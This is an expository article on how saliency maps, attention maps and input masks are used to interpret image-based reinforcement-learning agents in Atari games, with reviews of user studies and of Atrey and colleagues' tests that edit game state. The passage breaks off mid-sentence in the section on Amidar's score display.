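# Saliency-Guided Input Masking and the Legibility of a Learning Agent's Attention

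## What attention maps, saliency overlays and input masks show about an agent

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents observe their environment only through images. Someone watching such an agent can see what it does, but not which parts of the image its choices depend on. For example, an agent driving a simulated car might stay in its lane by following the painted lines or the shadow of the guard rail, and on a familiar road its driving would look the same either way.

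Researchers use several kinds of picture to close this gap. A saliency map, computed from outside the agent, scores each region of the image by how much the agent's output depends on it. An attention map shows the weights that a layer inside the agent assigns to regions as it processes the image. An input mask weakens or removes parts of the image before the agent receives them. When overlaid on a frame, they all look much alike, such as a patch of colour on a ball or a paddle, so it is easy to mistake one for another.

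### From frame to action in Pong

Most test cases in this field are games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and Pong is the simplest to picture. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth across the screen. In a standard research version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. Each frame is a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels, and the agent chooses among six joystick actions. It gains points when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses points when the ball gets past its own.

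*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) set the pattern for turning such frames into actions. Its network, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes in the last four greyscale frames together, each shrunk and cropped to 84 × 84 pixels. A single still of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that four frames in a row let the network pick up movement. The reward is the change in the game score, reduced to −1, 0 or +1. The network returns a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total reward the agent will go on to collect if it takes that action now. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except when it is deliberately exploring.

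Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used another common design, in which the agent receives only the current frame, at 80 × 80 pixels. Recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network carries over from each frame to the next, makes up for the missing history. The network outputs a logit, or raw score, for each action, plus a value estimate, so it has seven outputs for Pong's six actions. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The policy is the whole rule that leads from observations to action probabilities. The value estimate is the total reward the agent can expect from this point on, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

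### Saliency maps, computed from outside

One way to build a saliency map is to compute the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which output f changes when pixel i changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every pixel. If slightly brightening a pixel beside the ball would change the logit for "up" a lot, that pixel appears bright in the map.

Gradient maps are exactly defined and quick to compute, but they tend to be scattered and hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a gradient may describe a change that no realistic frame could show. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use a linear model to illustrate another problem. If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so a linear Pong agent would get the same map whether or not the ball was on the screen. The problem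 is less severe in deep networks, but Fong and Vedaldi think it can explain why those networks' gradient maps are so diffuse. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, produces clearer but less detailed maps. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, says it uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a convolutional layer (a layer of small image filters) and keeps the positive part of their sum.

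The alternative is to change a piece of the image and run the network again. Greydanus and colleagues blur the current frame softly around one point, feed it to the agent in place of the original, and leave all earlier frames as they were. Then they compare the logits. With z for the original logits and z′ for the logits after blurring, the score of that point is

S = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

which is half the sum of the squared differences. They repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen and tint the frame with it, usually in blue for the policy. A second map, in red, uses the same formula on the value estimate.

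An agent with two actions might have logits of (2.0, 0.5) on the original frame and (1.2, 0.9) when the ball is blurred. The differences are 0.8 and −0.4, their squares are 0.64 and 0.16, and half the sum of the squares is 0.40. The blur lowers the probability of the first action from 82 to 57 per cent.

S does not show how the blur changes the agent's policy. If the blur had moved the logits to (2.8, 0.1), S would still be 0.40, but the agent would choose the first action 94 per cent of the time. If both logits had risen by 0.63, S would again be 0.40, but the policy would not have changed, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A bright region is therefore one where the blur changes the logits, whether or not it changes the policy.

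Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found what looks like a practical effect of this weakness. They replaced the weights of trained DQN agents with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. A map that reflects what an agent has learned should change a lot. Maps from the Greydanus score depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the decision. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions, increased this dependence sharply. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference.

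Blurring a spot is one case of a general recipe that Fong and Vedaldi wrote down for image classifiers. A mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the new image is, pixel by pixel,

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · filler

Where m is 1, the image stays as it was, where m is 0, the filler replaces it, and values in between mix the two. The filler can be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral; a grey square, for example, removes the ball but adds edges. When Fong and Vedaldi used an algorithm to search for the smallest mask that would suppress a classifier's answer, it sometimes produced structured swirls that disrupted the network's output but left the object largely uncovered. They reduced the problem by forcing the masks to be smooth and by jittering the image.

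The choice of filler can decide the result for Atari agents too. Huber and colleagues hid whole frames, uncovered them a few pixels at a time starting with the most salient, and measured how far the agent's output recovered along the way. When the hidden pixels were black, maps made by blacking out squares scored 3.08 on Ms. Pac-Man, against 0.53 for a random ordering. When the hidden pixels were random noise, the same maps scored 0.54 and the random ordering scored 0.85. So an overlay of this kind measures sensitivity to one way of altering the input, and a region that does not look salient when covered with black squares may well look salient when covered with noise.

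### Attention maps and input masks

An attention map does not require a second run of the network, because the network already computes the attention weights as it processes the image. Typically, convolutional layers first reduce the image to a coarse grid of features. An attention layer then gives each cell of the grid a weight, in some networks by matching queries against keys, and passes on the weighted features. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this mask-based attention and distinguish it from patch-based attention, which divides the image into patches and scores each for relevance.

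Attention weights are real quantities inside the agent, which is an advantage over any outside estimate. But each weight applies to a feature that can depend on a large area of the frame. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the code of an Atari network whose convolutional layers turn an 84 × 84 frame into a 7 × 7 grid. Given the filter sizes, each cell draws on a square of 36 × 36 pixels, which spans more than two-fifths of the frame's width. If an attention layer sat on top of that grid, a weight displayed as a small spot over the ball could be large because of a nearby paddle. A large weight also doesn't show whether later layers use what they receive. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a language model's built-in interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it by the same standards as explanations added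 afterwards. The argument applies to game-playing agents with little change.

An input mask makes the masking formula part of the agent, so the policy receives x′ and never x. The filler is often zero, which leaves x′ = m · x. Some designs apply the mask to early features instead of pixels. A soft mask can take any value between 0 and 1, while a hard mask takes only 0 or 1. Soft masks are easier to fit because an algorithm can adjust them in small steps. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of methods that delete parts of the input, lists continuous values among the optimisation tricks used to produce visually compelling masks.

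A soft mask dims parts of the input without removing them completely. Suppose the ball has brightness 0.9 on a background of 0.3, and the mask value there is 0.1. The policy then receives 0.09 for the ball and 0.03 for the background. The ball keeps a tenth of its contrast, and a network trained on the masked input can recover it by learning weights ten times as large. The policy may therefore still use a region that looks dim under a soft mask.

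A hard mask can support the stronger conclusion that the policy cannot use what the mask removed. If m is 0 over a region and the filler does not depend on what was there, two frames that differ only inside that region become the same x′ and so produce the same logits. This follows from the arithmetic, without any experiment on the agent. A blurred copy will not work as filler, since it still contains the ball in smeared form. The shape of the mask must also not vary with the hidden content, and the agent's memory must not have kept that content from an earlier frame. Otherwise there is mask leakage, and the region only appears to be gone. Even without leakage, the mask does not show which of the remaining content the policy uses, and the policy may ignore most of it.

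Some training methods use saliency maps to mask the input. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of a value function for each image, keeps only the top-ranked pixels, and uses the masked images to guide what the network learns to represent. A fault in the saliency map then affects what the agent learns, as well as giving a misleading picture of it.

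### Readability, human-likeness and faithfulness

A map can be good in different ways. Readability is how easily and consistently people can say what it points to. Human-likeness is how closely it matches where people look or what they mark as important. Faithfulness is how well it reflects the features that the policy's decisions depend on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, sets a strict requirement for faithfulness, that a map mark all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

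Greydanus and colleagues built a test case in which a saliency map that is faithful to the agent highlights pixels no human player would look at. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, which encoded the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents trained on frames with random hints. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by behaviour alone, but the saliency maps differed clearly, with the hint pixels bright for the agents that could use them.

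As the ball approached their ordinary Pong agent, the map highlighted almost nothing but the agent's own paddle, and the ball was not highlighted. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent and hardly needed the ball's position. The map is easy to read and quite unlike human attention, but it may not faithfully show what the policy depends on. The blur changed only the current frame. The agent's memory could still hold the ball's earlier positions, which may be enough to work out the current one in a predictable game, so the policy could depend heavily on the ball and still produce the same map. In a separate experiment, the researchers shrank the memory values by 1 per cent and found the largest effect just before the ball met the paddle. They treat that result as preliminary, since any disturbance might matter most at that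 moment.

An explanation can also be readable and human-like without being at all faithful. An overlay that highlighted the ball in every frame, whatever the agent, would look sensible to most viewers, even though it would be identical for an untrained network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot detect this lack of faithfulness, because people who need an explanation do not already understand the model, and so they rate how convincing the explanation is. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

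In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) trace the underlying difficulty to the lack of independent knowledge of a trained network's inner workings against which to check a map. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console, whose mechanism is fully known, as a program through which gradients can flow. The program matches a reference emulator exactly, in memory and on screen, for all 64 supported games. Researchers can now compare a gradient map of the console with its known mechanism. So far Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this on the path from joystick to screen, and explaining an agent that plays will take further work.

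### How researchers class and use these methods

Saulières reviews more than 250 works up to 2024 and classifies saliency maps as explanations of single actions. Of the 32 works Saulières counts that use these maps, 15 rely on attention mechanisms, 10 on perturbation and 7 on gradients. Saulières treats "attention map" and "attention mask" as other names for a saliency map, a common practice that hides differences in how the maps are produced. Of 238 papers focused on explaining reinforcement learning, Saulières found only 55 that compare their explanations with those of another method.

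Echchahed and Castro consider attention in terms of performance. They class it as one of six families of methods for learning compact representations of images. They list easier interpretation as a benefit, and extra parameters and weak generalisation under heavy distraction as drawbacks. They recommend perturbation to find out which parts of the input an agent relies on.

The usual practice is still to draw maps for a few frames from one trained agent and have a person interpret them. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages storytelling. They instead add up the saliency for each object, track the totals through training, and pair them with tests of behaviour, because the totals alone cannot establish that a policy uses an object. In a version of Pong with a second, unrewarded ball,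 that ball continued to receive some saliency, and in controlled trials the agents still sometimes went after it.

Beylier and colleagues' clearest result comes from Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. They trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. About 60 per cent of the saliency fell on the bricks for DQN and a close relative, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. When they changed the bricks' colour, the scores of DQN and its relative fell almost to zero, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks, which the agents did not attend to, had no measurable effect on any of the four.

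## User studies of saliency overlays in Breakout and a strategy game

Greydanus and colleagues knew where to look for the hint pixels in their saliency maps because they had added the pixels themselves. A newcomer watching the same agent doesn't know where to look. To test whether overlays help newcomers, researchers have to show them the overlays, ask questions and mark the answers, so they need to know the right answers. For most trained agents they don't, because they draw the map to find out what the agent relies on.

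### The hint-pixel survey in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the cue themselves. In the row of hint pixels, they lit only the one for the expert's most probable action, so an agent could predict the expert by reading off the lit pixel. They call the agents that received these hints overfit, because their skill depends on an artefact of the training environment. The control agents received random hints and had to learn from the game itself. Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above human level and the two kinds looked alike in play.

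It is rare to know this much about what information an agent can use. In ordinary Breakout, the ball's current and earlier positions and the paddle's position carry overlapping information, so agents could reach the same score by using them in different ways. But the hints were sufficient for one agent and useless to the other.

The overfit agents could succeed by copying the hints, but the set-up does not show that they ignored everything else. In some frames, their saliency maps also highlighted the ball. Scrambling the hints while a trained agent played would have shown directly how much it depended on them.

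Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout, then watched the same videos with saliency overlays. After each pair of videos, they answered multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with overlays |
|---|---|---|
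| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Among the 31 students, correct answers rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the overlays. Thirteen students still did not pick the control agent.

The students also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7 per cent named the ball after the plain videos, and the same share named the hint pixels after the overlays. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent. The researchers thought this was probably because the overlay showed the agent tracking the paddle and bricks too. The control agent had no planted answer, so nobody can say whether the students' view of it became more accurate.

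The size of the benefit is hard to judge because everyone saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Some students might have noticed the dots on a second viewing anyway, or taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. The numbers are also small. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.016. If ten switched to it and three away, the p-value is about 0.09. Greydanus and colleagues report only the totals, which fit both cases. The best evidence that the overlays made the difference is in the comments, where students generally said they changed their minds because the overfit agent attended to "the green dots".

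The cue was also unusually easy to recognise. It sat at the edge of the frame, apart from every object in the game, so students could find it suspicious without understanding Breakout. Overfitting is harder to spot in the Pong agent whose overlay covered little but its own paddle. A paddle is a sensible thing to attend to, and the researchers inferred overfitting only because they knew the opponent was predictable. The survey therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that overlays can help non-experts notice when an agent relies on something that plainly does not belong in the game.

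### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

A year later, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported a larger experiment at the same university. None of the 124 participants had taken an AI course or was majoring in computer science. One group saw saliency maps, one saw a display called reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score.

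The researchers built a simplified real-time strategy game so that all participants would face the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack one of the objects around it. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies suffer damage. Once it has destroyed something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before seeing what the agent did and their group's explanation.

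Reward bars split the agent's estimate of future reward into parts. An ordinary Q-value shows that the agent prefers one action to another but not why. Anderson and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly forts. The total for action a in state s is the sum over the types c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the agent estimates that attacking a large fort will bring +90 from damage to enemies and −40 from later damage to allies, while attacking a small fort will bring +50 and −10. The totals are 50 and 40, so the agent attacks the large fort. The bars show that it chose this attack despite the larger expected loss among its allies. Reward bars are more faithful than saliency overlays here, because the agent chooses by adding up exactly these numbers. However, they do not show which parts of the image produced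 the numbers.

Whereas Greydanus and colleagues blurred patches of the screen to make saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues changed properties of whole objects. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a large object small, swapped a city for a fort or altered an object's health by 30 per cent. They recorded how far each reward estimate moved and made a separate map for each of these five kinds of information. Participants were told that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description is easy to grasp but inaccurate, since the maps measure sensitivity to a change and the agent has no gaze.

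After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. Anderson and colleagues treated these descriptions as evidence of each person's mental model, meaning their internal picture of how the system operates. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer journal account, gives the scoring scheme. Four ideas earned 25 per cent each:

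- the agent acts consistently;
- it tries to maximise its score;
- it attacks enemies and not friends;
- it prefers large, healthy targets.

Finer points raised an answer's score slightly, and errors lowered it slightly. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2 per cent. One of them then scored the rest.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also pooled the groups and found that participants who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0858). The published test statistics imply that reward bars accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores and saliency maps for about 2.4 per cent. Both pooled comparisons include the group that saw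 both explanations, so neither isolates the effect of one explanation alone.

The scoring may have favoured the bars. The four ideas are the principles the designers wanted the agent to follow, and the bars show two of them almost directly, the pursuit of score and the difference between friends and enemies. A saliency map relates mainly to the preference for large, healthy targets. A test about which features of the map drove a decision might have produced a different result.

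Some of the written answers show more clearly what each display contributed. Eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the future penalty for harming its allies, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent had learned to expect these penalties because it sometimes attacked at random during training, which it no longer did afterwards. A saliency map could hardly have revealed the overestimate, because it shows how much the estimate changes, not whether it is too high. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants had seen them, so ten out of 15 could easily be chance.

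The predictions were less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At one of these, control participants got the answer right with a simple rule, that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. At every decision, the group with both explanations took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time that each explanation added on its own. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups together.

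Saliency maps may have been essential for predicting one decision, in which the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had only reward bars predicted it wrongly. Comments from people who had both the maps and the bars suggest that the maps alerted them to the importance of the tank's own health.

### Pac-Man videos with and without overlays

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, made the comparison missing from the Breakout survey, between people who saw a video with an overlay and different people who saw the same video without one. Their 133 online participants watched short summaries of three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had trained on the ordinary score, one received reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The overlays used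 layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output for one action backwards, layer by layer, among the input pixels.

The researchers also varied which moments the summaries showed. Some showed typical moments of play, while others showed moments when the agent's Q-values differed most between actions, so its choice mattered. Participants chose up to three objects they thought most important to each agent's strategy, described the strategy, and said which of two agents they would rather have play for them.

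Choosing important moments clearly helped participants, but adding overlays did not. With important moments, the average score for picking objects was 2.5 without overlays and 2.55 with them. With typical moments, it was 1.5 without overlays and 0.73 with them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether overlays would help, and for typical moments p was 0.965, which is so close to 1 that it suggests overlays made scores worse. Two other results leaned in favour of overlays. People who saw them wrote somewhat better descriptions of strategy when the moments were important (p = 0.088) and were somewhat better at choosing between agents when the moments were typical (p = 0.062). Neither result is strong evidence, particularly because the study made many comparisons.

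*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2022), a shorter account of the study, discusses possible reasons why the overlays had so little effect. Most participants never mentioned using them when they justified their answers. A moving highlight is hard to follow in a video, even with a pause button. One participant could see where the agent "looked" but did not know whether looking around widely was better than concentrating on a small area. This last difficulty is specific to agents. A highlight on a dog's face readily explains why an image classifier answered "dog", but a highlight on a ghost doesn't show whether an agent is fleeing from it, chasing it or using it as a landmark.

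An earlier Pac-Man experiment, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), fits this pattern. Participants could match saliency maps of game objects to the scenes they came from, so the maps were readable in a basic sense. But Huber and colleagues, reviewing the experiment, found that the maps gave no clear advantage in predicting the agent's next action.

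### Studies from 2025

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that many studies rely on people's own ratings of how well they understand an agent. They recommend questions with checkable answers, such as what the agent will do next, what goal it is pursuing, or what change to the scene would make it act differently. The last question comes closest to testing faithfulness, because a person can answer it only by knowing what the policy depends on. In the Breakout survey, that question would have been how each agent would play without the hint pixels.

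Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game state with an explanation and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each person tried four kinds of explanation. They chose correctly 22.5 per cent of the time with saliency maps, 28.7 per cent with a short description of the agent's next action, 34.9 per cent with a forecast of its coming rewards, and 53.0 per cent with a video of the agent in a similar situation during training.

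With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers said it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map can convey a goal only if people and the network agree on which features matter for it. Another, simpler reason may be that an agent that avoids ghosts and one that runs into them both need to know where the ghosts are, so a bright ghost on the map fits either goal.

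People were also unaware that the maps did not help them. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with saliency maps, and about 24 per cent of those 188 were correct. With the training videos, accuracy mostly rose with confidence.

This is a hard test for a saliency map, which is meant to explain a single action, not reveal a long-term goal. The result shows that people drew confident conclusions that the maps could not support. It does not show that the maps made people worse at the task, because Towers and colleagues had no group that saw the game state without an explanation.

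Two other studies from 2025 tested no overlays, but they help explain the assumptions viewers bring to one. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked what people infer from an agent's behaviour alone. They interviewed nine people who watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake on a small grid. They then gave questionnaires to 34 others, who watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training. The questionnaires produced 816 open answers about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning.

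Participants followed the general course of learning well, and their estimates of progress rose steadily in both tasks, in line with the robots' actual rewards. But they explained that progress in human terms. They described the robots as remembering, reasoning and realising mistakes, and one thought the agent on the lake wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. The interviews may have encouraged this by asking what was going on in the agent's "brain", but similar descriptions appeared in the questionnaires, which used plainer language. Someone who already thinks of an agent this way could easily take a bright patch in a saliency overlay as a sign that the agent is deliberately looking there, though Hilpert and colleagues did not test this.

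*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) also used agents with a known weakness. The agents learned to make coffee from odd ingredients in a simple two-dimensional world that never changed during training, and they failed when the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object. The 70 participants had to identify what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being correct.

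All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the right action. A reverse world model produced these pictures. This is a network that takes a state and the action that led to it, and infers the state in which that action began. With the pictures, 64.86 per cent of diagnoses were correct, against 26.52 per cent without them, and the gain held in all four scenarios. People with the pictures also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others, unlike the participants in the strategy game who had two displays to study.

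The pictures are more useful than an overlay because they show what would have to be different for the agent to act differently, not just where something matters. Huber, Demmler and colleagues had already found in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) that similar generated frames helped people work out the strategies of Pac-Man agents. In one example, an agent takes a detour, and the altered frame shows that it would have taken the direct route if a ghost had not been there.

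The coffee experiment may make the pictures seem more informative about the policy than they are. The agents had trained in only one fixed layout, and the reverse world model learned from the same experience, so its pictures would tend to resemble that layout. A participant could then find the fault by comparing two images. A photograph of the kitchen in its original layout might have helped nearly as much, but Singh and colleagues did not include a group that saw one.

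## Testing overlay claims by changing the game: Breakout and Amidar

Singh and colleagues could grade their participants' diagnoses because they had moved, blocked or removed the object themselves. Researchers can test an explanation drawn from a saliency map in the same way, by changing the environment and checking whether the agent and the map respond as the explanation predicts. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that researchers rarely ran such tests, and presents three on Atari agents.

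### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, perturbation maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues, attention maps, and object maps, which show how much the Q-values change when a whole object disappears. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent, and together they made 46 claims, all about Atari games. Every claim treated a bright region as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

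Two of those three claims came from one team. Its maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the team put an extra pellet beside a route the agent knew. The agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, the team turned a triangle of spaceships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third claim concerned Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air. Another team suspected that its agent had not learned this, watched more games, and found that the agent died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

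The other claims often inferred more than a saliency map can show. When the bright region in a racing game moved from the cars to the countdown of cars left to pass, one team wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another wrote that a Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this unfalsifiable because it is unclear what observation would count against it. Researchers could test the Seaquest claim, for example by swapping the pictures of divers and enemies and counting the shots, but they would first have to decide what behavior would show that the agent had made this mistake.

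### Claims that a changed game can refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in one form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, X might be the bricks, R the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and B moving the paddle to send the ball towards that tunnel. A researcher can measure X on the map and B in the game, but R is inside the network, so the evidence for it has to come from how X and B respond when something changes.

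A game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks, and draws each frame from it. Saliency methods usually alter the frame but not the state, a change that Atrey and colleagues call a distortion. The game could never draw a blurred ball, so the network's response to one may mean little. A "semantics-preserving" change alters the state but keeps the concept the claim is about. For example, a tunnel is still a tunnel in a mirrored scene. A "fat-hand" change alters the state and disturbs that concept too, as when moving the player also changes which enemies are near.

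Atrey and colleagues edited the state with *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), software from their own university that rewrites Atari games so that a researcher can pause play, change any object and resume. The original games are much harder to edit because they keep their state in unlabelled memory, though a later tool called HackAtari does edit that memory directly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), HackAtari offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games.

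The agents in all three tests were trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. Atrey and colleagues made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the altered states, and calculated an object's saliency by averaging the map's values in a box around it.

### The Breakout tunnel

A good Breakout player knocks out a column of bricks and sends the ball through the gap. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, clearing many bricks quickly. Strong agents do this too, and their saliency maps seem to show them planning it. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent entered or left a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and that once the tunnel's location became salient, it stayed so until the tunnel was finished.

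Atrey and colleagues began with a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when it moved. They mirrored the bricks alone, then the bricks, ball and paddle together, and the bright pattern did not carry over in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways instead, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return.

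This rules out the general claim that a tunnel attracts saliency wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues conclude that location is confounded with the tunnel, or at least that the effect depends heavily on location. They also write that neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle is responsible for the brightness, but the evidence doesn't show this. The tunnel could still be necessary for the brightness in one part of the screen, for example if the agent aims only at tunnels on the right.

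Behavioural tests suggest that Breakout agents do have such preferences. Foley and colleagues trained two agents with PPO, another common algorithm, for 10 million and 50 million steps. For every brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and timed how long each agent took to finish it. The median ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The first agent tended to send the ball to the right side and the second to the centre column, whatever the layout. The second agent otherwise played well, averaging 777 out of a possible 864 points, and it coped with most launch angles, including many it had probably never met in training. The DQN agent in *Graying the black box* (2016) also favoured one place, carving its tunnel on the left.

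### Whether a faithful map must follow a reflection

The tunnel test assumes, as Atrey and colleagues state openly, that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when someone manipulates the environment. Training does not guarantee this invariance, though it is reasonable to want. Convolutional filters need not be symmetrical, and the layers after them usually have separate weights for the left and right of the screen.

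Suppose a Breakout policy were perfectly symmetrical. Let R be the operation that mirrors a frame x. The logits for Rx would then be those for x with "left" and "right" swapped, and P can stand for that swap. Blurring a point p in the original frame changes the logits from z to z′. Blurring the mirrored point in the mirrored frame changes them from Pz to Pz′. The saliency score from Greydanus and colleagues adds up squared differences, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so

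S(Rp, Rx) = ½ ‖Pz − Pz′‖² = ½ ‖z − z′‖² = S(p, x)

If the network's logits were symmetrical, the perturbation map of the mirrored frame would be an exact mirror image of the first map. The uneven maps therefore show that the network's logits are not symmetrical, and they give no reason to think that the maps misrepresent the agent. For example, a network that responded only to the right half of the screen would have a faithful map that went dark when the tunnel moved to the left.

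The argument holds only if everything the network receives is mirrored exactly, but Atrey and colleagues mirrored only the ball, paddle and bricks. Mirroring the bricks alone, or sliding them sideways, is not a symmetry of Breakout, because the side walls stay where they are. The ball has to take a different path to the tunnel, so even an ideal player would treat the new scene differently.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, require a faithful saliency map to move with the image when the model's output stays the same under a symmetry. They measure this by the cosine similarity between the map of the transformed image and the transformed original map, averaged over all the symmetries, where 1 is perfect. In one of their examples, a clothing classifier gave "t-shirt" exactly the same probability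 before and after the transformation, but Gradient SHAP, a popular gradient-based method, produced different maps. The map is at fault in that example because the classifier is known to be invariant, whereas an ordinary Breakout agent is not known to be.

A map can also pass the reflection test without being faithful. A map that only outlined the edges in a frame would highlight the tunnel wherever it was moved, for any agent. A better test would record where the agent sends the ball in each altered scene and check whether the map highlights the tunnel only when the agent aims at it. Atrey and colleagues compared the maps but did not report where the ball went.

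### The score display in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player runs along the lines of a grid, earns points for each segment it covers for the first time, and dies if it touches one of five enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. A person would glance at the score now and then but wouldn't need it to choose a direction.

Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves sees the same scores in the same order, and the number on the screen could tell it how far along its route it is. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide, which let it follow similar paths in every game. They tested this by manipulating the displayed score in four ways:

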